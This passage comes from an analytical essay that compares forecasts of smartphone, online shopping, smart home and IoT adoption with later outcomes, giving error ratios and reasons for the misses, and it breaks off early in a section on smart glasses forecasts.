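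Ballmer objected mainly to the price of $500 with a contract, but within months of the launch Apple cut the larger model from $599 to $399. In July 2008 a new model with the same storage cost American buyers $199. AT&T, the operator, paid Apple part of the price and recovered the money through monthly bills. It raised its data plan from $20 to $30 a month at the same time, so the phone and data together cost $919 over a two-year contract, up from $879, even though the shop price had halved. Ballmer said in 2016 that building the price into the monthly bill had been Apple's innovation, and that he wished he had thought of it. But operators had been doing this since the early years of the car phone. Sheth and Sisodia describe them as selling handsets below cost and earning the money back from calls, as with razors and blades.

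The subsidy alone doesn't explain the iPhone's growth. The 2008 model also used a faster mobile network, went on sale in more countries, and came with the App Store, where other companies could sell software for it. Earlier internet services on phones had disappointed. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, written around 2001, lists small screens, limited keypads, slow connections and the high cost of data as likely reasons. Someone who concluded from this that people did not want the internet on a phone would have been assuming the product would stay the same, much as forecasters had done with the car phone.

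By 2011 the category was well established, and analysts were trying to predict which operating system would lead. In February of that year Nokia, the largest phone maker, had agreed to replace its own system with Microsoft's Windows Phone. The research firm IDC then forecast that Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the smartphone market in 2015. Its competitor Gartner forecast 19.5% and published figures for the other systems too:

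| | Gartner's 2011 forecast for 2015 | Actual sales in 2015 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1.1 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.8 |
| Android's share | 48.8% | about 82% | 0.6 |
| Windows Phone's share | 19.5% | about 2% | 10 |
| iPhone's share | 17.2% | about 16% | 1.1 |
| BlackBerry's share | 11.1% | under 1% | over 11 |

Gartner's forecast of the category was only about 20% too low, but it overestimated Windows Phone's share by a factor of about ten. Both firms seem to have expected many of Nokia's customers to stay with Nokia when it changed operating systems. Those customers bought Android phones instead, which many manufacturers sold at a wide range of prices.

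App stores made it harder for an operating system with few users to keep them. Suppose that adapting an app to another system costs $500,000 and brings in 10 cents for each phone that uses the system. The developer needs 5 million phones to break even. A system with 4 million will not get the app, and some of its users will choose a different phone next time. Instagram, for example, came out on the iPhone in 2010 but reached Windows Phone only in late 2013. The videophone also failed to reach critical mass, but because it had too few users rather than too few developers.

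A customer who turned down a Windows Phone because it lacked an app usually bought another smartphone. A large error in forecasting one company's sales therefore had little effect on the forecast of total smartphone sales.

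## Online shopping: trust, payment security and delivery

American forecasts of mobile phone use stayed too low for two decades, but forecasts of online shopping were too low in 1995, too high at the height of the dot-com boom, and in several cases too low again after the crash. Online shopping also required people to give a card number to a company they might never have dealt with, which makes it a useful case for testing whether a lack of trust explains such errors.

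### A dismissal in 1995

On 27 February 1995, Newsweek published "The Internet? Bah!", an essay by Clifford Stoll, a scientist who had been online for two decades. According to The 1995 Blog (2015), Stoll answered predictions that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet with "Uh, sure." In a passage reproduced by Elon University, he wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He added that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that even if there were, the internet would lack salespeople.

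Amazon opened that July. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) begins with the last quarter of 1999, when American retailers sold $5.2 billion online, or 0.6% of all retail sales. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, they sold $335.7 billion, or 17.2% of the total, according to the Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

Stoll gave no number or date, so his essay has no error ratio, and how wrong it looks depends on the date of the check. In 2000, five years after the essay, online sales were about 1% of retail, and a reader could have thought he was right. He also mocked the idea that shops would become obsolete, and more than 80% of retail sales are still offline. But within ten years he was wrong about books and airline tickets. The research firm Forrester expected 20% of book sales and 26% of travel sales to be online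 in 2005.

### Matching the definitions

Research firms published forecasts of "electronic commerce" with numbers and dates, but they defined the term very differently. *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999), a chapter of an OECD study, lists a dozen forecasts for 2000 to 2002 that range from $10 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Many included sales between businesses, which made up 90% of the 1995 to 1997 sales that the chapter adds up from individual companies. Anyone who read such a total as a forecast of online shopping would have overstated consumer sales about tenfold.

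Forecasts of consumer sales often included travel, which the Census series leaves out because the bureau doesn't class travel agencies as retailers. In 1998 Forrester predicted online sales of $108 billion in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. That was almost double the Census total of $55.7 billion for 2003, but the forecast included nearly $30 billion of travel. Forrester later estimated sales including travel at $141.4 billion in 2004, up 23.8% in a year, which implies about $114 billion in 2003. By that measure, the forecast was about 5% too low.

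This comparison is also imperfect, because Forrester's later count included cars, which the 1998 forecast left out, and the firm was measuring the outcome of its own forecast. Another Forrester release put online retail in 2003 at only $95.7 billion. Still, the forecast was within about 15% of both figures.

The table compares forecasts with the closest available measure of the outcome. The earliest forecasts come from Elon University and Nicholls (1998), in *Consumer E-Commerce Will Jump to $26 Billion by 2002*. Giga's forecast comes from Insurance Journal (2000). Jupiter's later forecasts come from The Media Leader's *Jupiter Projects Healthy Growth For Online Retail Market* and MediaPost's *Study Finds Online Retail To Reach $65 Billion in '04* (2004). The last forecast comes from APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester*.

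| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome includes travel? | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Forrester | $2.3 billion in 1998 | $7.7 billion | Yes | 0.30 |
| 1995 | Jupiter | $3.1 billion in 1998 | $7.7 billion | Yes | 0.40 |
| 1998 | eMarketer | $26 billion in 2002 | $76 billion | Yes | 0.34 |
| 1998 | Forrester | $108 billion in 2003 | $114 billion | Yes | 0.95 |
| 1999 | Forrester | $184 billion in 2004 | $141 billion | Yes | 1.30 |
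| 2000 | Giga | $233 billion in 2004 | $141 billion | Yes | 1.65 |
| 2000 | Forrester | $269 billion in 2005 | $176 billion | Yes | 1.52 |
| 2003 | Jupiter | $105 billion in 2007 | $133 billion | No | 0.79 |
| 2004 | Jupiter | $117 billion in 2008 | $138 billion | No | 0.85 |
| About 2015 | Forrester | $480 billion in 2019 | $554 billion | No | 0.87 |

The outcome for 1998 comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Edition of Statistical Abstract Shows Boom in Internet Sales*. A 1999 magazine article put the figure at more than $13 billion, which would make the errors in the first two forecasts larger. The figure for 2002 is Forrester's, as reported in The Media Leader's *INSIGHTanalysis*. Jupiter's definition in 2003 was a little narrower than the Census Bureau's, which accounts for part of its apparent error. Some forecasts after the crash were too low, but eMarketer's was close. In April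 2003 it predicted $88.1 billion for 2005, and the Census total was $88.8 billion.

### Why the boom forecasts were too high

Forecasts of online shopping for 2003 got worse as the date approached, unlike forecasts of mobile phone use. Forrester raised its figure from $108 billion to $144 billion, and in 2000 to $154 billion for purchases made on personal computers alone, according to its report *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*. *Chasing Retail's Tail* (Davis, 2000) quotes the Forrester analyst Seema Williams as saying, "Nobody believed any of this before holiday '98." Christmas sales that year beat even an optimistic forecast, and online spending more than doubled in 1999.

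Research firms had an interest in making the market look large, as the OECD chapter also noted. That interest can't explain the change by itself, because they had it in 1995 too, when their forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. They also lacked good data. UNCTAD's *E-Commerce and Development Report 2001* (2001) lists estimates of American online shopping in 2000, a year already over, that range from $23.1 billion to $38.8 billion.

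Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* predicted that the number of households shopping online would rise from 17 million in 1999 to 49 million in 2004, and that their average annual spending would rise from $1,167 to $3,738. Spending per household was probably the larger error. Jupiter estimated that 82 million people shopped online in 2002, so 49 million households by 2004 was plausible. But Jupiter's figures imply that average spending per shopper, excluding travel, was $492 in 2000 and $493 in 2002. New shoppers may have held down the average by buying little at first.

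Forrester had expected spending to rise as households began to buy groceries and other everyday goods online. It seems to have predicted fairly well how many households would shop online, but overestimated how much each would spend.

Even so, the $184 billion forecast for the whole market was only a year or two early. Sales including travel reached $176.4 billion in 2005, and Forrester expected them to pass $200 billion in 2006. An investor who believed the forecast could still lose everything on a company that needed the revenue sooner.

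### Groceries and Webvan

Forecasts of online grocery sales were much worse. Coriolis Research's *eGrocery* (2000) collected several of them. For 2003, Jupiter predicted $7.5 billion and Forrester $10.8 billion. Forrester later estimated that Americans had bought $3.7 billion of food and drink online that year, about half of Jupiter's forecast and a third of its own. eMarketer predicted $33.6 billion by 2002, nine times what people bought a year after that date. Andersen Consulting predicted $85 billion by 2007, twelve times the roughly $7 billion that Forrester's estimates in *Projected Online Retail Sales* give for that year.

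Forrester meant its forecast to be cautious. In InternetNews' *Online Grocery Sales $10.8 Billion in 2003*, Forrester analyst Maria LaTour Kadison said online grocery would remain "a tiny market" for five years. Forrester listed limited geographic coverage, delivery fees and a small target audience as obstacles. These were the right problems, but Forrester still underestimated their effect.

Webvan, a Californian company that began delivering groceries in June 1999, planned for a much larger market than the one that developed. Its chief executive, George Shaheen, a former head of Andersen Consulting, expected online grocers to take 10 to 15% of a $650 billion market. A month after the launch, Webvan hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build 26 automated warehouses for $1 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*. Each warehouse could handle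 $300 million in sales a year, according to Coriolis Research. All 26 could have handled $7.8 billion, more than twice what Americans spent on all online groceries in 2003.

Investors valued Webvan at $7.9 billion on its first day of trading in November 1999, when Kroger, the largest American supermarket operator, was worth $18.3 billion (The Seattle Times' *HomeGrocer, Webvan* (2001)). Webvan's sales that year were $13.3 million. Early in 2000, its Oakland warehouse was processing about 2,000 orders a day, a quarter of its designed capacity. By March 2001 the shares had fallen from an offer price of $15 to less than a dollar (Mendelson's *Webvan* (2001)). The company went bankrupt later that year.

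Delivery costs explain much of the failure. Coriolis Research estimates that under Webvan's model, a van and driver cost $20 to $24 an hour. At five deliveries an hour, each delivery costs $4 to $5, or about 5% of a typical order. If customers live so far apart that the van can make only two, each costs $10 to $12, or more than a tenth of the order. Grocers' profit margins are too thin to absorb this easily.

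In 2000, *The last mile to nowhere*, by Houston, Chung and colleagues, took Forrester's forecasts for 2004 as given and divided the expected online sales of physical goods by the area of each city. Most large cities outside New York would have about $1 million of online sales per square mile a year, or less than $3,000 a day. That's around 30 orders of $100, shared among all online sellers. Even if Forrester's forecasts were exactly right, same-day delivery companies would have too few customers on each street.

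Houston and colleagues also expected supermarkets to compete strongly because they could let customers order online and collect from a nearby shop. This was much closer to what happened than the boom forecasts, which were wrong about both the timing and the form of online grocery shopping. It became common in the United States only during the pandemic that began in 2020, and supermarkets handled many of the orders from their existing shops.

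### What had to be in place

Online shopping depended on several kinds of complementary infrastructure, but most of them existed before the forecasts or were already on the way:

| Condition | When it was available | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on cardholders' losses | Since the early 1970s | Already law in 1995 |
| Refunds for goods bought at a distance | Long before the internet | Already normal for catalogues |
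| Parcel delivery | Long before the internet | Already national in 1995 |
| Encrypted card payment | From about 1995 | Yes, companies were already introducing it |
| Ratings of sellers by buyers | From about 1996, on eBay | Hardly in 1995, easily by 1998 |
| Fast home internet | Rare in 2000, common by 2007 | Yes, but not how fast it would spread |
| Cheap home delivery of fresh food | Not for most homes during the boom | Its absence was clear, but not when it would end |

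When Stoll wrote, commerce on the web was very new. *The Economic and Social Impact of Electronic Commerce* (1999) dates the end of restrictions on commercial internet use to 1991 and the release of the first widely used browsers to 1993 and 1994. Netscape, which made one of these browsers, was already adding encryption for card numbers. Stoll had reason to doubt a method that few people had tried, but a forecaster could have seen that companies were working on security.

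American law also limited what customers owed for fraudulent charges to $50 if their credit card number was stolen. At a hypothetical fraud rate of one in 1,000 purchases, the expected loss would be at most 5 cents per purchase, plus the trouble of disputing the charges. But people who feared losing thousands of dollars may not have known about the limit, so it would not necessarily have reassured them.

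Catalogue shopping was the best available precedent for online shopping. According to Houston and colleagues, Americans were spending $57 billion a year on goods from catalogues, often without seeing the product or meeting the seller. The US Postal Service and UPS shipped 85% of catalogue products and soon delivered 87% of online orders, so an online bookseller didn't need to build a delivery network. A forecaster who treated online shopping as a better kind of catalogue could have predicted early that it would work for books and clothes, and that fresh food would be harder.

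Early online shopping, such as ordering a book, did not require fast home internet. Online retail sales reached $27 billion in 2000, when most homes with internet access still used a slow telephone connection. Faster connections probably increased sales later.

### Whether lack of trust kept people from buying

In its 1998 forecast, Forrester assumed that online sales would soar as consumers overcame their concerns about security and privacy. AT&T's Molnar had similarly assumed that Picturephone users would stop worrying about how they looked. Online sales grew roughly as Forrester expected, but the Picturephone failed. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether a particular fear will fade, as well as whether it exists.

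Comparing types of goods gives some evidence about how much the fear of card theft mattered. Forrester expected computer products to reach 48% online in 2005 and books 20%, while groceries had reached less than 1% in 2003. Fear of card theft can't explain that gap, because a thief can misuse a card number equally well whether its owner was buying a book or groceries. Delivery costs can explain much of it, and so can a different kind of trust, since grocery customers had to let someone else choose their fresh produce.

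Jupiter's estimates also give a rough upper limit on how much trust contributed to the growth in online retail spending, which rose by a factor of 1.68 between 2000 and 2002. The number of people online grew by a factor of 1.25 and the share of them who shopped online by 1.34, while spending per shopper hardly changed. Even if growing trust caused the entire rise in the share who shopped, it would account for a little over half of the growth in spending, measured in logarithms. The true effect was probably smaller, because selection, prices and websites were improving too. But trust could also have increased spending by experienced shoppers, and newcomers' small first purchases would hide that increase in the average.

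It is harder to establish whether people had to trust online shops before they used them. Forrester's *eCommerce Bustles As The PC Era Finally Yields To The Internet-Savvy Population* reports that in 1999 only 13% of people who had been online for less than six months had bought anything there. Jupiter estimated that 39% of all internet users shopped online in 2000. This fits the idea that trust grows from use, at least of the internet in general. In 2003 Jupiter named online experience as one of the most important drivers of growth. But newcomers had also had less time to buy anything, and early internet users were probably richer and keener on technology to begin with.

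Surveys of people who already shopped online can't show whether they trusted it before they started or came to trust it by using it. In a March 2001 Jupiter survey, 68% of online buyers said they registered with a site before making a purchase, and 50% said they registered to store personal information there (MediaPost's *Just an Online Minute... Death of Online Retail?*). These figures leave out everyone who was too worried to buy. A better study would measure people's fears before their first online purchase, then follow both those who bought and those who didn't. If fearful people were less likely to buy, trust affected whether people started shopping online. If buyers' fears then shrank more than non-buyers' fears, trust also grew from use.

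Bad experiences didn't stop online spending from growing. InternetNews' *Holiday Sales Could Lift Online Spending* (1999) reports that satisfaction among online shoppers fell from 88% in the second quarter of 1998 to 74% in the fourth. Jupiter warned that newer customers would be less forgiving, but spending still rose by 124% in 1999. Dissatisfied customers could try another online shop, so one company's lost sales didn't necessarily reduce the total.

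### The pandemic jump

In 2020 many people had to shop online whether they trusted it or not. Online sales rose from 11.9% of American retail sales in the first quarter to 16.3% in the second, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, expanded because it assumed that the online share of retail sales had permanently jumped ahead by five to ten years. It cut staff in 2022 after concluding that this assumption was wrong.

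*E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, judged the unusual growth likely to be temporary. It compared the jump of 4.1 percentage points in 2020 with an average rise of 0.49 points a year from 1998 to 2019. But that average understated the recent pace, because e-commerce's share in Census data had risen by 0.92 points a year in the five years to the end of 2019.

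These figures lead to very different projections for the last quarter of 2025, when the actual share was 16.7%:

| Assumption | Projected share | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 0.49 points a year from the end of 2019 | 14.1% | 0.85 |
| Growth of 0.92 points a year from the end of 2019 | 16.7% | 1.00 |
| The whole jump lasts, and growth of 0.92 points a year continues from there | 21.4% | 1.28 |

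The online share fell to 14.2% by the second quarter of 2022, still above its level before the pandemic, and then rose again. By late 2025 it was where the pre-pandemic trend would have put it. The exact match is partly luck, since a trend based on only the last two years before the pandemic would give 17.5%. On either trend, the pandemic seems to have brought forward a few years of growth without permanently raising the share.

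Months of forced practice in 2020 apparently didn't raise the online share of shopping permanently, as they should have if inexperience had still been keeping many people away. Perhaps most Americans already knew how to shop online and chose physical shops for other reasons. This is weak evidence about 1995, when hardly anyone had tried online shopping. The explanation may not hold for groceries either, because many households first ordered food online during the pandemic, and slower growth elsewhere could hide lasting growth in online grocery shopping in the total.

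## Smart homes: installation, compatibility and small benefits

A smart home has devices, such as lights, locks, thermostats and cameras, that people can monitor or control over a network. It creates new work for the household, which has to install the devices, connect them and keep them running, whereas with online shopping the shop and the delivery company did most of the work. In the 2010s one research firm forecast fairly well how many households would own at least one such device, but forecasts of the total number of devices were much too high.

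### Homes of the future

After the Second World War, companies such as GE, Monsanto and Frigidaire promised suburban housewives homes that would cook and clean automatically, according to Rottinghaus in *The Old is New Again in Tomorrow's Smart Homes*. Builders in the United States and Europe later put up a series of automated demonstration houses, but Forester (1992) wrote in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* that "by and large they have left consumers cold". He cited a British study which found that people could use a few extra warning lights on their cookers but were not interested in home robots, wall-sized screens or automated lighting.

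The demonstration houses came with no numerical or dated forecast, so they have no error ratio. Forester gives a forecast for a related product, videotex, which showed news and other information on a screen at home. In 1980 forecasters expected 5% of American households to have it by 1985. Fewer than 1% had it in the early 1990s, so the forecast was more than five times too high even several years after its target date.

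Forester also listed products that had reached the home, including microwave ovens, video recorders and answering machines, to show that home life had changed little despite them. The list also shows that households were willing to buy products that did a complete job by themselves and could be bought separately.

He called home banking and home shopping failures, but both later spread over the internet. His scepticism about automated homes held up longer. At the end of 2014, only 6% of North American households had a smart home system, according to the research firm Berg Insight.

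### Fifty billion connected devices

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, the chief executive of Ericsson, told shareholders that the world would have 50 billion internet-connected devices by 2020. He reasoned that everything that would benefit from a connection would get one, according to CircleID's *Ericsson Predicts 50 Billion Connections by 2020*. Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices* lists some of the projections behind the forecast: 3 billion well-off subscribers, with 5 to 10 devices each in mature markets, plus 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. Even if every subscriber had that many devices, the total would be 20 to 35 billion, leaving at least 15 billion to come from elsewhere.

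The network equipment maker Cisco published the same forecast a year later in *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011), a paper by its chief futurist. The paper starts from 500 million devices in 2003 and applies a finding by Chinese researchers that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. That calculation gives 1.2 billion devices in 2010 and 4.6 billion in 2020. But the paper's total for 2010 is 12.5 billion, which would have required doubling every 18 months. The forecast of 50 billion comes from doubling that total twice in ten years, so it rests on a starting figure that the stated method doesn't explain.

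Cisco also predicted 25 billion devices for 2015. Its *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My* later put the actual number at 16.3 billion, so the error ratio was 1.5 after only four years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) cites a 2012 IBM forecast of a trillion devices by 2015, which was about 60 times too high.

The error for 2020 depends on what counts as a connected device. "Internet of Things" (IoT) usually means connected objects other than phones, tablets and computers. The counts below come from IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), IoT Business News' *Broadband IoT set to overtake 2G and 3G* (2021), which reproduces Ericsson's figures, IoT M2M Council's *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (2020), which quotes the connectivity company Eseye, and ABI Research's *By 2026, Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total* (2020):

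| Count for 2020 | Billion | 50 billion divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| All connected devices (IoT Analytics) | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| IoT connections (Ericsson) | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| IoT devices (IoT Analytics) | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Connections (Eseye) | about 9 | 5.6 |
| IoT devices (ABI Research) | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the original forecast of 50 billion covered everything from phones to tractors, as Hunn explains in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*. Hunn adds that the total included about 20 billion IoT devices on mobile phone networks, which Ericsson sells equipment for. Ericsson counted 1.6 billion of those devices in 2020, so that part of the forecast was more than 12 times too high.

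An inaccurate forecast can look accurate if it is compared with the wrong figure. In 2016 the research firm Gartner forecast that there would be 20.8 billion connected devices in 2020, excluding phones, tablets and computers. The actual number was 11.7 billion, so the forecast was 78% too high. It seems only 4% too low if it is compared with the total of 21.7 billion connected devices, which includes phones, tablets and computers.

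Analysts also often estimate the installed base by adding up the devices sold over the years and subtracting those that owners have probably thrown away. But some buyers never connect their devices. An analyst at IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that perhaps only half of internet-capable gadgets for cars ever go online. A family that buys a washing machine with Wi-Fi can therefore be counted as an adopter even if it never uses the connection.

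By the original definition, the forecast may be about ten years early. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that IoT Analytics expected 21.1 billion IoT devices at the end of 2025 and 39 billion in 2030. If there are still roughly 10 billion phones and computers, as in 2020, the total would reach about 49 billion in 2030. Counting IoT devices alone, the forecast would come true in the early 2030s or later. These are still forecasts, and IoT Analytics has missed before. Its 2018 prediction of 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025 was almost exactly right, but in 2020 it raised the figure to 30.9 billion, partly because of the success of smart speakers.

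### Counting a home as smart

Berg Insight has forecast the number of smart homes in North America almost every year since 2015. According to PR Newswire (2015), it counts a product as a smart home system only if its interface is a phone app or web page, which rules out ordinary timers and remote controls. A home needs only one such product to count as smart.

The table's forecasts come from PR Newswire, Berg Insight's *Number of Smart Homes in EU and N.A. Reached 17.9M in 2015* (2016), Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Home Forecast* (2017), Berg Insight's *Number of Smart Homes in Europe and North America Reached 45 Million* (2018), New Electronics' *Smart homes in Europe and North America reached 64 million in 2018*, and Security World Market's *North America found to be World's most advanced smart home market*. The outcomes are Berg Insight's own later counts, from Security World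 Market, IoT Now, and Advanced Television's *120m smart homes in US, Europe* (2023), *Forecast* (2024) and *Forecast* (2025).

| Forecast made | For the end of | Forecast (million homes) | Later count (million homes) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2019 | 38.2 | 43.1 | 0.89 |
| 2016 | 2020 | 46.2 | 51.2 | 0.90 |
| 2017 | 2021 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 1.42 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 63 | 57.5 | 1.10 |
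| 2019 | 2023 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 0.99 |
| 2020 | 2024 | 77.9 | 66.7 | 1.17 |

These are good results for forecasts four or five years ahead. The worst of them missed because Berg started with too high a count of existing smart homes, though its expected growth was about right. In 2017 Berg believed that North America already had 21.8 million smart homes. A year later it reported 22.3 million after growth of 40.7%, which implies that the earlier figure should have been 15.8 million. If Berg had applied its forecast growth to that lower figure, it would have predicted 53 million homes for 2021, only 3% too many.

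The outcomes are uncertain too. Berg's count for 2021 is almost the same as the one it first published for 2020, although it was reporting strong growth, so it probably revised the 2020 figure down. If the true number for 2020 was about 45 million, the 2016 forecast was slightly too high instead of 10% too low.

Other firms were much further off. Gartner's *Competition Is Increasing to Be the IoT Gateway to the Connected Home* (2015) predicted 500 to 700 million "smart connected homes" worldwide by 2020. Berg counted 103 million in 2020 in North America and Europe, which together have only about 380 million households. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Berg's leaves out Asia and Gartner was probably using a looser definition. Gartner estimated that there were already 100 to 200 million smart homes in 2015, when Berg counted 18 million in its two regions. Acquity Group, a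 consultancy, forecast in 2014 that 69% of consumers would own a connected device for the home by 2019, according to BetaNews' *Gartner makes the silliest claim yet regarding Internet of Things adoption* (2014). Berg's figure for North American households in 2019 was 30%.

BetaNews mocked Gartner's forecast of the number of devices per home. *A Typical Family Home Could Contain More Than 500 Smart Devices* (2014) made that forecast for affluent countries in 2022. Figures from Bäckman (2019), an analyst at Berg, imply about six devices per smart home in 2018. Even if that number had grown fivefold by 2022, Gartner's figure would have been about 17 times too high.

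### Why homes fill up slowly

Gartner argued that price would seldom be an obstacle, because the cost of making an object smart would fall toward $1. But cheaper chips don't reduce the household's work. The buyer has to check that a device works with the ones already in the house, install it, connect it to the home network and usually set up an account and an app. Later, the household has to install security updates, replace dead batteries, and reconnect everything when it gets a new router.

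Suppose a smart light saves its owner five seconds a day, or about 30 minutes a year. If setup takes 20 minutes and the light needs two 10-minute repairs a year, the owner loses 10 minutes in the first year and gains 10 in each later year. Faults also add up across devices. If each device works on 99% of days, independently of the others, a home with 20 of them will have at least one fault on 18% of days, or about 66 days a year.

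With hundreds of devices, maintenance would be a regular chore. The battery in one current motion sensor lasts up to three years on an older wireless system and about two on a newer one, according to matter-smarthome's *The Matter Standard in 2026*. If each battery lasted two years, a home with 250 such sensors would need 125 battery changes a year, or about one every three days.

Large appliances have a further limit, because most people don't replace a working oven to get a smart one. Suppose that every household has one oven, that ovens last exactly 10 or 15 years, and that their ages are evenly spread. Each year, households then replace a tenth or a fifteenth of them. The table shows the share of households with a smart oven if every new oven is smart from the start, and if the smart share of new ovens is 10% in the first year and rises by 10 points a year:

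| | 10-year life | 15-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Every new oven is smart, after 5 years | 50% | 33% |
| Every new oven is smart, after 10 years | 100% | 67% |
| Smart share rises gradually, after 5 years | 15% | 10% |
| Smart share rises gradually, after 10 years | 55% | 37% |

If only half of owners connect their ovens, the last row falls to 28% and 18%. Advertising cannot raise penetration above the figures in the first two rows unless people discard ovens early. This limit does not apply to bulbs, cameras and speakers because households can add them at any time, which helps explain why they spread first.

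Gartner foresaw much of this. Its 2014 release said that people rarely replace large appliances, few consumers saw enough value in remote-controlled switches, and incompatible products would keep the market fragmented through 2020. Like Forrester with online groceries, Gartner identified the right obstacles but still published a forecast that was far too high. Cisco's paper took the obstacles less seriously. It listed missing standards among the three largest barriers, but said that solving them was only a matter of time.

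### Matter, a common standard

In 2022, a large group of manufacturers, including Amazon, Apple and Google, released Matter, a common standard for smart home devices. A device that supports Matter should work with any company's app or speaker. Many consumers wanted something like this. In a Gartner survey that Energy Matters describes, 55% of respondents said they would prefer one app for all their connected devices.

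By 2026 many products supported Matter, though the number again depends on what is counted. Snowball Tech, a manufacturer, cites more than 7,100 certified products. The matter-smarthome website lists just over 750, because it combines national versions and different colours of the same product and leaves out devices with too little public information. Ikea now sells some Matter devices for less than $10.

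Compatibility is still incomplete because Amazon, Apple and Google each choose which parts of the standard to support. At the start of 2026, one of Ikea's new remote controls did not work with Google's system, and its water leak detector did not work with Amazon's. According to matter-smarthome, a buyer sometimes has to use a device to find out what it does.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes the version released in June 2026, which deals with some of these problems. An owner can set up a bulb by holding a phone near it before screwing it in, and apps from several companies can manage one shared network. But each manufacturer decides when to adopt these features.

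Matter has not visibly sped up the spread of smart homes. Berg's count of smart homes in North America grew by 12% in 2022, 6% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These figures are a weak test, since cheap Matter products arrived later and the count rises only when a household gets its first device. A standard should help most when households add more devices, so its effect would show up in the number of devices per home.

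### Fear or nuisance

Worries about security and about what companies do with personal data do not seem to have been the main obstacle to smart home adoption, although Gartner warned in 2014 that consumers would have them. If they had been, the most intrusive devices should have sold worst. A security camera can expose far more about a family than a smart oven can, yet Berg's 2025 list of the most popular products includes security cameras, door locks and speakers with microphones, along with thermostats and light bulbs.

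A device's usefulness seems to matter more than how much information it collects. Martin Apelgren, an analyst at Berg, expects sales to grow fastest for products with a tangible benefit, such as cameras that improve safety, heating controls that lower bills and robot vacuum cleaners that save time. Remote-controlled switches and dimmers collected little information but still found few buyers for years.

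The fears may still have had an effect. People who bought cameras may have been less worried than those who didn't, or may have wanted the protection enough to accept the risk. Visitors had no say in the purchase, which became a bigger problem with wearable cameras. Security also causes some of the nuisance, since a careful owner has to choose passwords and install updates. To separate the effects of fear and nuisance, an experiment could offer buyers two cameras that differ only in whether they store video at home or send it to the manufacturer, and measure how much more buyers would pay for home storage. Selling the same speaker with and without a microphone wouldn't separate these effects, because the microphone also makes the speaker easy to use.

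### Smart speakers and their successors

Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests through an assistant called Alexa, in November 2014, two months after Gartner's forecast of 500 devices. By 2018 smart speakers had made audio and video the largest category in Berg's count of devices. The speakers avoided most of the problems above. A buyer plugged in one device and connected it to the home network, and it was useful at once, even if few other people owned one and the house had no other smart products.

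People mostly used smart speakers to play music, set timers, check the weather and ask simple questions. Many owners had no lights or locks for the speaker to control, but Berg's definition still counted their homes as smart. If, for example, 10 million of the 43.1 million smart homes in 2019 had only a speaker, excluding them would leave 33.1 million, and Berg's 2015 forecast would change from 11% too low to 15% too high. Much of the growth that forecasters expected from home automation may have come from speakers that people used much like radios. If so, the forecasters were wrong about the form smart homes would take, and the total doesn't show that error.

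In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its Alexa assistant rebuilt on language models like those behind chatbots. Amazon was still running an early access programme in January 2026, when it let participants use the assistant and control their devices through a web browser (matter-smarthome, 2026). A language model can make a smart home easier to use, because the owner no longer has to remember exact commands or program each routine by hand. But Alexa+ can't get data from a leak detector that Amazon's system doesn't support, and someone still has to change the batteries in the devices.

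Amazon can add the new assistant to speakers that people already own, so the number of households with access will be a poor measure of demand. A better measure would be whether owners give it more tasks than they gave the old one, or buy more devices for it to control. Berg calls AI "likely to be a transformative technology for the smart home industry", but it expects the number of smart homes in North America to grow by only about 6% a year, more slowly than in 2024, to reach 90.9 million in 2029.

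## Smart glasses: the objections of people who are not the buyer

Smart glasses can film anyone the wearer looks at, anywhere, while a home security camera mostly films residents and their visitors. The people being filmed don't buy the glasses, but they can make wearing them unpleasant or press for a ban. In 2013 analysts expected sales of millions of pairs a year within five years. Google stopped selling its version to consumers in January 2015, after about 10,000 sales. Meta now sells millions of pairs a year, although many people still object to strangers filming them.

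### Forecasts for a launch that never came

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a camera and a tiny screen at its edge. Google began shipping a $1,500 test version to developers in April 2013 and opened sales to the American public in May 2014. Forecasters expected a cheaper mass-market version to follow:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Product | Forecast annual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | IHS (high case) | All smart glasses | 434,000 in 2014, 6.6 million in 2016 |
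| November 2013 | Juniper Research | All smart glasses | 10 million in 2018 |
| Before the planned 2014 launch | BI Intelligence | Google Glass only | 21 million in 2018 |

The figures come from MediaPost's *10 Million Smart Glasses To Ship In Next 4 Years* (2013), BGR's *Smart glasses shipments seen hitting 10 million by 2018* (2013) and Business Insider's *Google Glass Will Become A Mainstream Product And Sell Millions By 2016*.

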